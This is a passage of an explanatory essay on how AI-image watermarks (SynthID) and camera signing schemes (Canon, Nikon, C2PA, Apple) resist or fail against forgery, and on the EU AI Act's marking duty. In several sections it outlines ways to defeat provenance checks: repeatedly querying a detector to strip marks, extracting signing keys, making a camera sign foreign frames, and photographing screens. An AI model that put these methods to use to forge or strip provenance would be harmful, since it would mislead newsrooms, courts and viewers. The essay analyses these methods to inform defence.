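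Gowal and colleagues expect later versions to carry longer payloads, partly so that a watermark can contain a cryptographic signature. Anyone could then check the mark without being able to make one, so the decoder would no longer need to be secret. Common digital signatures take about 512 bits, nearly four times what SynthID-O stores. The signature would also have to be tied to a feature of the image that survives editing, because an ordinary hash changes when the image is edited.

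Someone who only wants to make a genuine photograph look fake can make the trivial edit that Young and colleagues describe. SynthID marks pictures that a participating tool has edited as well as those it has generated, and the website does not distinguish between them. Alves Reis similarly got genuine notes by ordering them from the genuine printer. No improvement to the encoder can prevent this. It would help if the detector reported how much of the picture was AI-generated, and DeepMind lists partly marked content as a problem for future work.

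### How a public detector helps attackers

A detector makes a poor method of removing watermarks reliable, because someone can check each result and try again before publishing the picture. Suppose a method defeats the mark only 5% of the time (an invented rate). Someone without a detector can't tell whether it worked and will be exposed 19 times out of 20. Someone with a detector needs 20 attempts on average and has a 95% chance of at least one success within 60, since $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$. Forgers can use a detector in the same way, stopping when the result changes to "detected".

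The National Research Council similarly warned in 2006 that counterfeiters could refine their notes by testing them on a machine that accepts cash. A vending machine returns a note it rejects, so a forger loses nothing by trying again. Murdoch's tests of Photoshop are an even closer parallel.

Google can guard its detector against repeated testing better than Adobe could. Photoshop's detector ran on the customer's own computer, so nobody could limit the number of tests. SynthID's detector runs on Google's servers, where a daily limit and a ban on bulk checking make large numbers of guesses slow. The fingerprint that Google keeps for 24 hours could in principle help it notice someone who keeps uploading slightly different versions of one picture. The detector's two plain answers also give an attacker much less information than a numerical score, which would show whether each change was helping.

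None of this stops somebody who needs only one picture. At a limit of 20 checks a day (another invented figure), the attacker in the example would have a 95% chance of success within three days, or within one day using three accounts. The limits protect mainly against people who want to strip marks from thousands of pictures or collect enough results to train an imitation of the decoder.

Opening the website also changed less than it might seem, because people had been able to run the same check in Gemini for months. Google counted 50 million checks there by May 2026. If the detector had stayed private, fact-checkers and ordinary users could not have identified the fakes described above. Banknotes avoid this dilemma because anyone can feel raised ink, but a forger who can test his copies by touch still has to buy a press to make them.

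### What marking costs

Marking a picture with SynthID costs almost nothing. DeepMind wanted it to add no more than a single-digit percentage to the time needed to generate the picture, and once the encoder exists there is no paper or ink to buy. The low cost let Google mark billions of files, but it would also let anyone with a working copy of the encoder add marks as cheaply as Google does. A banknote's raised ink, by contrast, is expensive for forgers partly because it is expensive for the central bank.

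The secrecy of its networks and the robustness of its pattern protect SynthID. Robustness makes the mark harder to remove but does little to prevent forgery. A mark that survives more editing may even be easier to transfer to another image, so DeepMind has to train separately for a close fit between the mark and the content.

Secrecy is difficult to restore after a leak. Google can update the decoder, as it did after Full Fact's investigation, but replacing the encoder would protect only new pictures. The more than 180 billion files already in circulation would keep the old mark, and the detector would have to keep recognising it even if forgers could reproduce it. The old $100 notes posed a similar problem, but the Federal Reserve could retire them as they came back to it, whereas files don't come back to Google.

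## Canon's photo authentication key, extracted in 2010

Google keeps SynthID's networks on its own servers. When Canon began selling cameras that authenticate their own photographs, it couldn't keep the secret key on a server, because the camera had to do the calculation. Every one of these cameras therefore contained a key, and its owner could examine the camera for as long as they liked.

Canon came to call the system Original Data Security. It was meant to show that nobody had changed a file, including its recorded time and place, since the camera saved it. The Associated Press used it, and it could also authenticate photographs for use in court. Photographers could switch the system off, so a Canon photograph without the mark wasn't suspicious.

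### One secret in the camera and the card

The camera computed a keyed hash, a short code that depends on both the file and a secret number, rather than a digital signature. According to Canon's *EOS Original Data Security System Security Target* (2007), the secret was already in the camera and in a smart card that came with the checking kit.

Take the three pixels from the earlier toy example, with brightness 12, 7 and 19, and let the secret be 11. The camera adds all four numbers to get 49, divides by 33 and attaches the remainder, 16, to the picture. The card repeats the sum with its own copy of the secret and also gets 16. If somebody brightens the last pixel to 20, the card gets 17 and the codes no longer match. But a forger who knows the secret can replace the 16 with 17, and the card will accept the altered picture. (In the toy version, anyone could work out the secret from a single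 picture. A real keyed hash mixes the numbers too thoroughly for that.)

The Information-Technology Promotion Agency's *Certification Report* (2004), a Japanese security assessment of Canon's EOS-1D Mark II, describes how Canon's kit checked a photo. A user copied the photo to a computer and selected it in Canon's program. The smart card recomputed the photo's code, and the kit compared the result with the code from the camera. Canon sold three versions of the kit, starting in 2002. The last, from 2007, cost about $700.

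Canon's card used the same secret as the camera, so anyone who extracted the secret from either device could make valid codes. Digital signatures avoid this problem because checking one doesn't require the secret used to make it. Canon did prevent the simplest abuse of the card by letting a computer use it to check codes but not to make them.

In its security document, Canon wrote that it foresaw no threat of anyone reading the key, because the camera and card resisted tampering. It planned for attackers without advanced technical knowledge, reasoning that the system did not directly handle information of economic value. That assumption may have been reasonable for a builder documenting progress on a site, one of the uses mentioned in the 2004 assessment, but it was much less so for news agencies and courts, where a convincing fake could be worth a skilled attacker's time.

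### ElcomSoft's announcement

On 30 November 2010 the Moscow company ElcomSoft, which makes password-recovery and computer forensics tools, announced that it had extracted Canon's photo authentication keys. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) reports that the company had used the keys to authenticate altered photographs, and that Canon's latest verification kit accepted them as original. ElcomSoft published samples that anyone with the kit could check. One showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon. Another, according to Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010), showed the Statue of Liberty with a sickle.

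Dmitry Sklyarov, whom the FBI had once jailed for breaking the copy protection on Adobe's e-books, extracted the key. Computerworld reported from his presentation that every camera of the same model used the same secret in the second version of Canon's system. Canon wrote in its 2007 document that the key differed between cameras. Both accounts can be right, because Canon changed the design in 2007.

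Sklyarov (2011), in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*, compared the two designs. In the older one, all EOS 30D cameras shared a key, but the EOS 5D had another. In the newer one, each camera had its own secret value, yet a forger who knew the values from one camera could make valid codes for any other, apparently because the kit didn't check that the secret belonged to the camera named in the file. The newer design looked safer but was weaker in this respect, since breaking one camera was enough to forge codes for all of them, while breaking the older EOS 30D didn't help a forger against the EOS 5D.

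ElcomSoft (2010) slightly overstated its result when it claimed in a second press release that every Canon camera with the feature was vulnerable. Computerworld's list of ten models whose keys Sklyarov had extracted left out three older professional cameras with model-wide keys. Four months later Sklyarov acknowledged that he still could not forge codes for older models whose keys he lacked. Those models were probably no safer, but he hadn't shown that they could be broken.

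### Nikon's private key

Nikon's Image Authentication System had a better design than Canon's but also failed. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011) explained how it worked. The camera hashed the picture and its metadata separately, then signed both hashes with a private key. Nikon's checking software held only the public key, so a forger could learn nothing useful by taking the software apart. But the private key was in the camera, and ElcomSoft, where Vladimir Katalov was chief executive, announced on 28 April 2011 that it had extracted the key.

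ElcomSoft (2011) listed nine affected models, from the D200 to the D3X, and pointed out that the key could sign any picture, "even computer-generated". A valid signature therefore did not prove that a camera had taken the image.

It is less clear whether all nine models shared one key. Katalov wrote that the leak invalidated the signatures of every current Nikon model, which suggests that they did, and readers of *Nikon Image Authentication Software Cracked, Rendered Useless* (Reagan, 2011) drew that conclusion. However, one reader noticed that all four sample forgeries named a D3X as the camera, so ElcomSoft may have meant only that it could have extracted a key from any of the models.

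The evidence for the Nikon break is also weaker than the evidence for the Canon one. Imaging Resource's *Exploit found in Nikon Image Authentication, claims ElcomSoft* (2011) noted that the site had neither Nikon's nor ElcomSoft's software and had not verified the claims. Canon later confirmed the substance of the findings about its own system, but Nikon apparently never did. The evidence against Nikon's system is therefore ElcomSoft's account and sample pictures that owners of Nikon's $500 software could test.

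### The makers' responses

ElcomSoft reported the Canon problem to the company and to CERT, which coordinates the handling of security flaws, on 21 September 2010. On 15 October Canon released *Original Data Security Tools 1.9.0 Updater for Windows* (2010), a routine update to the software that the discovery had made unreliable. An ElcomSoft spokeswoman told Computerworld that a senior manager at Canon had eventually acknowledged the report, but in his slides the following March Sklyarov still complained of no response.

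Canon then warned its customers in an undated service notice, *Information Regarding Original Data Security and Original Data Verification Kits*, admitting that edited pictures "could be incorrectly verified as authentic". The notice covers all three kits and invites customers with concerns to contact support, but it offers no fix.

The Information-Technology Promotion Agency revoked its certificate for Canon's 2007 system on 1 July 2011. It kept the 2004 certificate and added a link to Canon's warning, because it judged that the flaw did not affect the original evaluation. This was correct, since that evaluation considered only attackers who were not experts, but it also means that buyers learned very little from the certificate about the attack that mattered.

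Katalov said ElcomSoft had contacted Nikon's offices in the US, Europe and Japan and received a standard reply telling customers to ask their dealer for help. He wrote that to repair the system, Nikon would have to redesign how its cameras stored the key, issue a new one, and update the checking software to reject the old one. He doubted that Nikon would think it worth the trouble.

Sklyarov thought Canon could do nothing for the cameras it had already sold. A software update might have given them a new key, but they would have stored it no more safely. For future models he recommended a separate chip that does the calculation without revealing the key, and a block on software not written by Canon. Boing Boing objected that the block would depend on another secret hidden in the camera and would shut out hobbyists who write their own improvements. This objection is weaker against a dedicated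 chip, which is harder to open, though the chip would still have to withstand any buyer who tried.

### The cost of forging with a leaked secret

The earlier formula for the cost of each forged banknote, $F/N + m$, also applies to photographs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that obtaining a camera's secret costs $50,000 in skilled labour and equipment, and signing each picture then costs a tenth of a cent in computing. The table compares these figures with those for the earlier hypothetical forger, who spent $1,000,000 on a press and $2 on each note.

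| Forger | Cost per forgery, 1,000 made | Cost per forgery, 1,000,000 made |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes from a press | $1,002 | $3 |
| Photographs signed with a stolen secret | about $50 | about 5 cents |

The press forger has to spend at least $2 a note on paper and ink, and a million notes cost her $3 million in total. The photograph forger spends about $51,000 to sign a million pictures, and his average cost per picture keeps falling towards a tenth of a cent as he signs more.

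Few people want a million forged photographs, so the more important difference is that only the first forger has to pay the fixed cost, whereas every new banknote forger needs access to a press. Somebody who wants to add $2,000 to an insurance claim won't spend $50,000 on extracting a key, but if another person has posted the key online, he can forge the one picture he needs for almost nothing. Boing Boing made this argument against Canon's design in 2010. Even if nearly all owners can't extract the key from their cameras, one who does can share it with the rest.

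ElcomSoft kept the technical details out of its announcements, so forging probably remained difficult for most people at first. Neither Katalov nor Sklyarov identified anyone who had used a stolen key to deceive, but Katalov asked, "how do we know that others haven't been doing this for years?" Unlike supernotes, which had flaws that the Federal Reserve could find, a forged code is identical to the one the camera would have produced, so checking it can't show whether they had.

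A thief can copy a secret key and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Canon learned that its keys had been extracted because the people who extracted them told the company. The owner of a stolen printing press knows it is gone, and police can end its use by seizing it, since it can print in only one place at a time. Copies of a key can be used in several countries at once, and seizing one doesn't stop the others.

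The extracted key also casts doubt on genuine photographs. Computerworld suggested that defence lawyers could now challenge photographic evidence that relied on the system, and Britain's Crown Prosecution Service said that courts would hear legal argument if they did. Katalov claimed that authenticated Canon pictures had become just as insecure as ordinary ones. That is a slight overstatement, since a forger still needed a key. But a lawyer can cast doubt on a genuine photograph by showing only that somebody could have forged it.

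### Separate keys and replacement keys

A camera maker can raise the forger's costs by giving each camera its own key and canceling any key that leaks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the forger has spent $50,000 learning how to extract keys, each further camera costs him $1,000, and the maker cancels each stolen key after 100 forged pictures. A thousand pictures would take ten cameras and cost $60 per picture. A million would take 10,000 cameras and cost about $10.05 per picture, compared with 5 cents when one key works indefinitely. Separate keys in effect give the forger a marginal cost of $10 per picture, which is higher than the banknote forger's.

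This works only if the maker notices that pictures are being forged. Otherwise a forger can use one key forever, and the cost falls back to 5 cents. Banknote forgers need large runs, which give banks many chances to catch them, but a single photograph in a court case may never be examined closely. The checking system must also refuse a key used in another camera's name, which Canon's kit apparently failed to do. Separate keys are much easier to manage with digital signatures than with Canon's method, because a checker can hold a long list of public keys without being able to forge anything.

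All cameras of a model shared one key, so if Canon cancelled it, the kit would have to reject every owner's genuine photographs too. Accepting only pictures dated before the leak doesn't solve this, because a forger who has the key can backdate the file, as the Paris counterfeiters backdated their $100 bills. An old photograph could still be accepted as genuine only if someone trustworthy had stored a copy, or at least its hash, before the leak. The Bank of Portugal could exchange suspect notes for good ones, but Canon had no comparable remedy for photographers.

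A company can generate a new key in seconds and send it out over the internet, while the United States needed years to design its 1996 banknotes. Nikon's more recent cameras hold a certificate that Nikon can revoke, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reports that Nikon decided to revoke all those already issued. In 2011, however, neither Canon nor Nikon announced a replacement key, so this speed was of little use to owners of their cameras. According to RedShark News, Canon's signed-photo system for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, built on the C2PA standard, reached customers only after July 2025, more than fourteen years after ElcomSoft's announcement.

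## The Nikon Z6III and signed photographs

Nikon returned to signed photographs on 27 August 2025, fourteen years after ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the signing key from the company's earlier cameras. A software update for the Z6III introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service, which attaches Content Credentials that follow the C2PA standard. Nikon offered it mainly to media organizations and others who need people to trust their pictures. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had made a Z6III sign a picture it had not taken, without learning the key.

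### What the camera signs

A Content Credential is a list of statements about a picture, which C2PA calls assertions. One might name the camera, and another contains a hash of the picture. The camera collects the assertions in a record, signs the record with its private key, and stores the record and the signature in the photograph's file.

The toy photograph from earlier had three pixels, with brightness 12, 7 and 19, and a hash of 5. Suppose the camera's record contains that 5 and a 9, which stands for the camera model. They add up to 14, which is less than 33, so the hash of the record is also 14. The camera raises 14 to the power of its private key, 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 20, as the signature.

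Checking software computes the hash of the pixels and gets 5, which matches the number in the record. Then it cubes the signature to get $20^3 = 8{,}000$, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 14, which matches the hash of the record.

If somebody brightens the last pixel to 20, the picture's hash becomes 6, and the first comparison fails because the record still contains a 5. A forger could change that 5 to a 6, but then the record's hash would be 15, while the signature would still give 14. He would need a new signature, which he can't make without the private key.

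A perfect copy passes both comparisons. But real cameras hash the bytes of the file, so even saving the picture with different compression breaks the match, as Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. Editing software that supports the standard gets around this by signing a new record that refers to the old one. Only the newest record can still match the pixels, so after an edit the viewer has to trust the editing program's record of what changed.

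C2PA doesn't try to stop people from deleting the record, which leaves the picture in the same position as any unsigned one.

### Certificates and trust lists

A camera's certificate comes from a third party called a certificate authority. Verification software accepts the certificate only if that authority is on its list of trusted authorities.

C2PA introduced an official trust list in January 2024, with version 2.0 of its specification. The coalition maintained the list informally for some time, but by 2025 it had become part of a public conformance programme, which any certificate authority can join if it meets the published requirements (C2PA, 2025). A second list covers companies that supply trusted time-stamps. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, runs a public checking website called Verify, which had used its own interim list. Companies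 had until the end of 2025 to apply for a place on the interim list before the official one replaced it (Content Authenticity Initiative, *Verify tool known certificate list*).

The trust list determines who can make a mark that others will accept, as control of the presses does for banknotes, but admission is much more open. Every checking program must recognise every authority on C2PA's list, so one careless authority would be a problem for all of them. C2PA's guidance mentions that an attacker might trick an authority into signing with somebody else's credentials.

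Even an honest certificate authority vouches only for the signer, which in C2PA's model has been a device or a program instead of a person since version 2.0. A valid credential from a Z6III therefore establishes that a Z6III signed the file, but Horshack showed that viewers couldn't safely infer that the camera also took the picture.

### The picture the camera had not taken

The flaw was in the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several frames into one picture. The camera let the user include a frame from a different camera, and signed the combination as if it had taken every frame. Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had turned on credentials in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then used the signing camera to combine that photograph with a black frame it had taken with its lens cap on. The signed result passed the check on the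 Verify website, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*.

Later that month, Horshack wrote software to convert an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed that too. This is the more serious forgery. A photograph of a screen may show traces of the screen, but here the camera signed an exact digital copy of the source image.

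Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that he went around the cryptography without cracking it. The camera signed whatever its software passed to the signing step, and nothing at that step checked where the pixels had come from. C2PA's guidance treats misuse of a legitimate signing product as a separate threat from theft of a key. Waterlow & Sons faced the same kind of misuse in 1925, when it printed genuine notes for a swindler.

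This method was also easier than extracting a key, as ElcomSoft did, which takes an expert in taking devices apart. The first forgery needed a camera, a memory card and an unsigned photograph. The pug image took some programming, but Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Horshack planned to release his converter as open-source software, partly because it had legitimate uses such as custom composition grids. Once it was public, the next forger would need to buy the camera but not write any software.

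### Suspension, revocation and the year that followed

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* noted that the company did not describe the fault. The suspension stopped photographers from getting new certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing until they next connected to Nikon's cloud service, which then deleted the certificate.

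Later in September, Nikon told its registered users by email that it was invalidating every certificate it had issued since the launch. It wrote that their pictures' credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied even to honest photographers' pictures, which Nikon could not tell from forgeries because the camera had signed both correctly.

Checking tools still accepted the forged pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explained that the C2PA software could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but that the available tools did so only if the user changed a setting. When Horshack turned the check on, the tools correctly rejected his pictures. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to run this check by default. He did not blame Nikon, telling PetaPixel that "Nikon has done everything they possibly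 could" about the flaw.

That seems fair for the first month. Nikon acted within a day of confirming the fault and cancelled the certificates within weeks. Neither Nikon nor Canon had any way to cancel certificates in 2011. But cancelling a certificate stops a forger only if viewers' software checks for the cancellation, much as a banknote recall works only if shops hear about it.

The repair has taken much longer. Horshack and PetaPixel had suggested that the camera could just stop signing multiple exposures, which few photographers would miss. Nearly a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled. Nikon updated the Z6III's software that October, and the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covers lens support, menu names and exposure faults but not credentials.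 Perhaps Nikon found problems beyond that one shooting mode, or too few customers wanted the feature to make the repair urgent.

C2PA's visible changes over the same period, the conformance programme and the move to the official trust list, concern who may sign. It is less clear whether verification tools now check for revocation by default.

### Time-stamps and revoked certificates

Revocation rules do more than list bad certificates, because a maker that cancels a certificate usually doesn't want to invalidate every honest picture signed with it. Old pictures are hard to tell from new ones, though, because a forger with a stolen key can set the camera's clock back, a problem Canon had not solved.

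C2PA addresses this with a trusted time-stamp. The signing device sends a hash to an independent company, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns them. The company never sees the picture, and the forger cannot get it to sign an old date. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, checking software can then confirm that a signature was made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate was later revoked.

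The table shows how this works in an invented case where a thief steals a key and the maker revokes it with effect from 10 September.

| Picture | Trusted time-stamp | Result of a check that asks about revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, signed on 1 September | 1 September | Valid |
| Forged on 20 September, camera clock set back to 1 September | 20 September | Invalid |
| Forged on 20 September, camera clock set back to 1 September | None | Invalid |
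| Genuine, signed on 1 September | None | Invalid |

The bottom row shows the rule's drawback. Without a trusted time, the software has to use the certificate's status on the day of the check, as the code in docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.1*, a 2026 version of the open-source C2PA library, does. Photographers in the field often have no connection to get a time-stamp, so C2PA allows another program to add one later. This protects the picture from then on, provided the time-stamp is added before the certificate is revoked.

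Time-stamps help when a key is stolen, because the date of the theft separates the good signatures from the doubtful ones. The Z6III had its flaw from the day the service launched, so there was no such date. C2PA lets an issuer revoke signatures according to their time-stamps, so Nikon could revoke them back to the launch, but this would also revoke the signatures on genuine pictures.

The same rules may help explain why tools didn't check for revocation. C2PA allows the signer to look up the certificate's status when signing and store the result with the picture, so viewers' software doesn't need to go online. This also keeps old pictures checkable after a company has closed. But a result stored on the day of signing can't reflect a flaw discovered a week later. For cameras, which have now failed in this way twice, checking at the time of viewing seems worth the trouble.

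### Keys inside the sensor

Camera makers can protect signing with hardware instead of relying on software. The Phoblographer contrasts the Z6III, which downloads its certificate from Nikon's cloud service, with Leica's approach of building a dedicated chip into the camera. Such a chip makes a key harder to steal, but it alone wouldn't have stopped Horshack, who never needed the key. To stop him, the camera would have had to sign the picture before any software could alter it.

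In Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, the image sensor signs the raw data as it captures them, before Apple's own software can change them. Apple (2026) criticised existing C2PA cameras for signing at the end of their processing, which could let an attacker feed in false pixels on the way from the sensor or alter the picture in a compromised operating system.

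If the photographer wants a viewable picture, the phone sends the signed raw data to Apple's servers, which check the signature, do the minimum processing needed and sign the result with Apple's own key. The photographer can still edit the ordinary version freely, because the reference version shows what the sensor recorded. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, compared the signed raw data to a film negative. He has campaigned for more than a decade for cameras that can prove what they recorded, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He called the design the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality.

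Horshack's method would probably fail against a sensor that signs only its own readings, because software combines the frames later. A forger would have to extract the sensor's private key, but Gregory explains that each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private half.

This restores some of the physical barrier that protects engraved banknotes. As in the earlier example of separate camera keys, the forger has to pay to extract a new key each time the maker cancels one. If extracting the key from a sensor cost $20,000 and Apple cancelled that key after 50 forged pictures (both figures are invented), each forgery would cost $400.

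The calculation depends on Apple noticing, and Apple has an advantage over any earlier camera maker because every reference picture has to go through its servers once, as if every banknote passed through the central bank before anyone could spend it. An AI model there scores how closely the raw data resemble a genuine sensor's output, and if one sensor's pictures drift too far from what is expected, Apple can revoke them all. According to Apple, the servers do this without letting anybody see the pictures.

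The servers are also the design's weak point. Apple signs all reference pictures with the same key, so nobody can tell whether two came from one phone. This protects photographers in dangerous places, but a thief who obtained the key could sign anything. Apple keeps it in a data centre rather than on millions of customers' devices, which is a great improvement on Canon's design. The public must still trust Apple about as much as people trust a central bank, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes developers who objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

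### Photographing a screen

None of this hardware stops someone from photographing a screen. C2PA's guidance gives the example of a high-definition television, but a projected or printed image also works. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, call this a recapture attack and consider it very effective against every technique that relies on provenance.

Apple's check on the raw data may not help much against photographs of a screen, because they also come from a genuine sensor. Software can look for signs of a screen, and Gregory writes that specialist camera apps have done so for some time. Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its analysis does.

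A forger will choose the cheapest method. If extracting a key costs $400 a picture and a good monitor costs $400 once, the expensive sensor mainly leads him to photograph a monitor instead. Key protection still matters because a photograph of a screen may look slightly wrong, and a forger with a key avoids that problem. But the cost of extracting a key is only an upper limit on the cost of a forgery, and carefully photographing a screen may cost far less.

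Apple's time-stamps limit the uses of a recaptured picture. The phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and another after taking a photograph, so the picture must date from between the two. Someone who photographs a fake scene on a screen today can pass it off as today's news, but not as evidence of something that happened last March. An ordinary C2PA time-stamp shows only that a picture existed by a certain time.

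### Credentials on social media

Most people see news photographs on social media, and a credential is useless to them if the platform deletes or hides it. In October 2026, *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (gen-ai.news, 2026) still described deletion on upload as a common problem. No reliable current count seems to exist of the platforms that keep credentials, or of those that display them to viewers.

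Platforms have been more active in labelling AI content. In July 2026, TikTok announced that it would join C2PA's steering committee, strengthen its detection and add an educational section to its app (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). In November, X was testing automatic labels for posts that might be AI-generated (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) reported in December that Instagram was putting more of the burden of labelling on the people who post.

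These measures do little for a photographer with a signed picture. Asking people to label their own AI images works worst on those who mean to deceive, and automatic detection would again produce many false alarms on a busy platform. The photographer needs the platform to pass on a record that already exists.

The losses compound at each step. If one photograph in 20 had a credential, three uploads in ten preserved it, and one viewer in ten looked at it (all invented figures), viewers would see a credential in 15 of every 10,000 viewings. Better cameras would increase only the share of photographs that have credentials.

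Some camera makers want a mark that survives uploading. Heise reported that Nikon had been developing a hidden watermark with the news agency Agence France-Presse since at least January 2024, so that people could verify a picture's origin after its record was lost. Sony was working with the Associated Press and Canon with Reuters. Heise worried that these separate projects would undermine the idea of a single standard.

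### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Many AI images now have a hidden watermark, and editing software can add a signed record to the same file. Nemecek and colleagues showed that the two can contradict each other while both pass their checks. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and put a watermark from Meta's Pixel Seal system in each. They then signed the images with either an honest record, which listed an AI model as the picture's creator, or a misleading one. In the misleading record, they listed only an edit in a photo program and left out the field for the picture's origin, an omission the C2PA specification allows.

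The researchers submitted three versions of one image to the Verify website. For the version without a record, the site reported no credential. For the one with the honest record, it identified the picture as AI-generated. For the one with the misleading record, it labelled the same pixels a human edit and did not mention AI. It also warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had signed with a certificate they made themselves. They expect the warning to disappear with a certificate from a trusted authority.

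To fix this, they run both checks and compare the results. If a valid record omits AI but the pixels contain an AI watermark, the software reports a contradiction. They tested this on seven sets of 500 images: one with no mark, one with only the watermark, one with honest records, and four with misleading records. In three of those four, they had first compressed the images, cropped them, or imitated a screenshot. The method classified all 3,500 images correctly.

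The watermark contains 256 bits, and the researchers counted it as present if at least 192 were correct. A picture with no watermark should match about 128 by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so the cutoff is eight standard deviations above the chance average. Marked images matched at least 90% of the bits, or about 230, even after the rough treatment.

All 3,500 images came from an AI model. The researchers did not test real photographs with valid camera credentials, which a newsroom would most want the method not to flag. They did not try to remove the watermark either. If an attacker stripped it, nothing would contradict the false record. The researchers admit that this would be more dangerous than a contradiction between the two, because no comparison could detect it. They also argue that removing a mark leaves a noticeable absence, but that is doubtful here, since genuine photographs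 also have no AI watermark.

A contradiction between an image's record and its watermark also doesn't necessarily mean fraud. A photographer who uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post may end up with an AI watermark and a record that doesn't mention the tool, simply because of poor software. An attacker could also create the conflict on purpose to discredit a real photograph. Comparing the two is most useful for deciding which pictures to examine again. It would have flagged Horshack's picture if the pug's generator had added a watermark that survived the conversion.

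Nemecek and colleagues would prefer to catch the problem earlier, by requiring editing programs to check for an existing watermark before they sign a picture. This would be straightforward with Pixel Seal, which is open source. But SynthID's detector runs on Google's servers, so either editing programs would have to send their customers' pictures to Google before saving them, or Google would have to give the programs' makers a detector it has worked to keep secret.

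## The European duty to mark AI output, compared with control of printing equipment

Google chose to watermark its pictures, and Adobe blocked images of banknotes at the request of central banks. But Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer image generators in the European Union to mark what their systems produce. Since 2 December 2026 this has applied to old systems as well as new ones. Unlike the AI Act, EU law on counterfeit money also makes it a crime to hold the tools of forgery.

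### Who has to mark what

Article 50 has separate rules for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding on courts, explain both roles. Providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a form that software can read, and must give people outside the company a way to detect the mark.

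Deployers must label deepfakes, meaning pictures, video or sound made or altered by AI that resemble real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. Viewers must be able to see or hear the label without special software, so an advertising agency can't rely on the machine-readable watermark that the image generator added.

The rules apply to companies outside the EU if people use their output there, but not to social media platforms that only pass on other people's pictures. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't require them to, so the signed record can disappear on upload even if the provider has complied fully.

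Providers can choose any technique that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The Commission interprets "robust" to mean that the mark should withstand deliberate attacks as well as ordinary edits. That is ambitious, because researchers have been successful at removing hidden watermarks. But the duty extends only to what is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art, so in practice it probably requires the best mark available rather than one that survives every attack.

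Minor edits are exempt. A program that removes red-eye or noise doesn't have to mark the result, but one that removes a person from a photograph must if the removal changes the picture's meaning. Editing tools that followed this distinction closely would stop an attacker from getting a real photograph labelled as AI by making a trivial AI edit to it. However, the exemption permits companies to leave minor edits unmarked but doesn't require them to.

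### Dates and fines

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm COBALT, gave providers of systems already on the market another four months to begin marking, but gave deployers no extra time. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted on 2 December that the grace period had ended.

The rule does not require anyone to mark AI pictures generated before August, so someone caught with an unmarked one can claim that it was made before then, much as the Paris counterfeiters backdated their dollars.

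The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which should include the largest services.

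### What the code of practice adds

Independent experts drafted a code of practice on marking AI content, and the Commission published the final version in June 2026. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show they comply with the law by following the code. Others have to prove it another way and can expect more questions from the authorities.

In practice, the code requires at least two layers of marking for images, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, identifies the layers as signed, time-stamped metadata and a hidden watermark. Young and colleagues at Microsoft had recommended the same combination. Signatories must also keep any metadata they recognise in pictures that users give their systems to transform, and must offer a detector that is normally free. Journalists,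 fact-checkers and researchers get free access with no limit on volume.

By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that a checker doesn't have to try each one. This would save time and reduce false alarms. If 20 companies each ran a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the errors were independent, a checker who tried all 20 would get a false alarm on about 2% of unmarked pictures, since $1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 0.02$.

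Freshfields lists several ways to meet this requirement, including a detector shared by multiple companies and a public "signpost" in the picture that indicates which detector to use. Because anyone can read the signpost, a deceiver can find and delete it. The watermark would remain, but the checker would again have to try every detector.

The Commission would like people to eventually be able to run detectors on their own devices, and accepts company-run detectors only until suitable standards exist. Local detection would work for signed metadata but not for SynthID, whose decoder has to stay secret.

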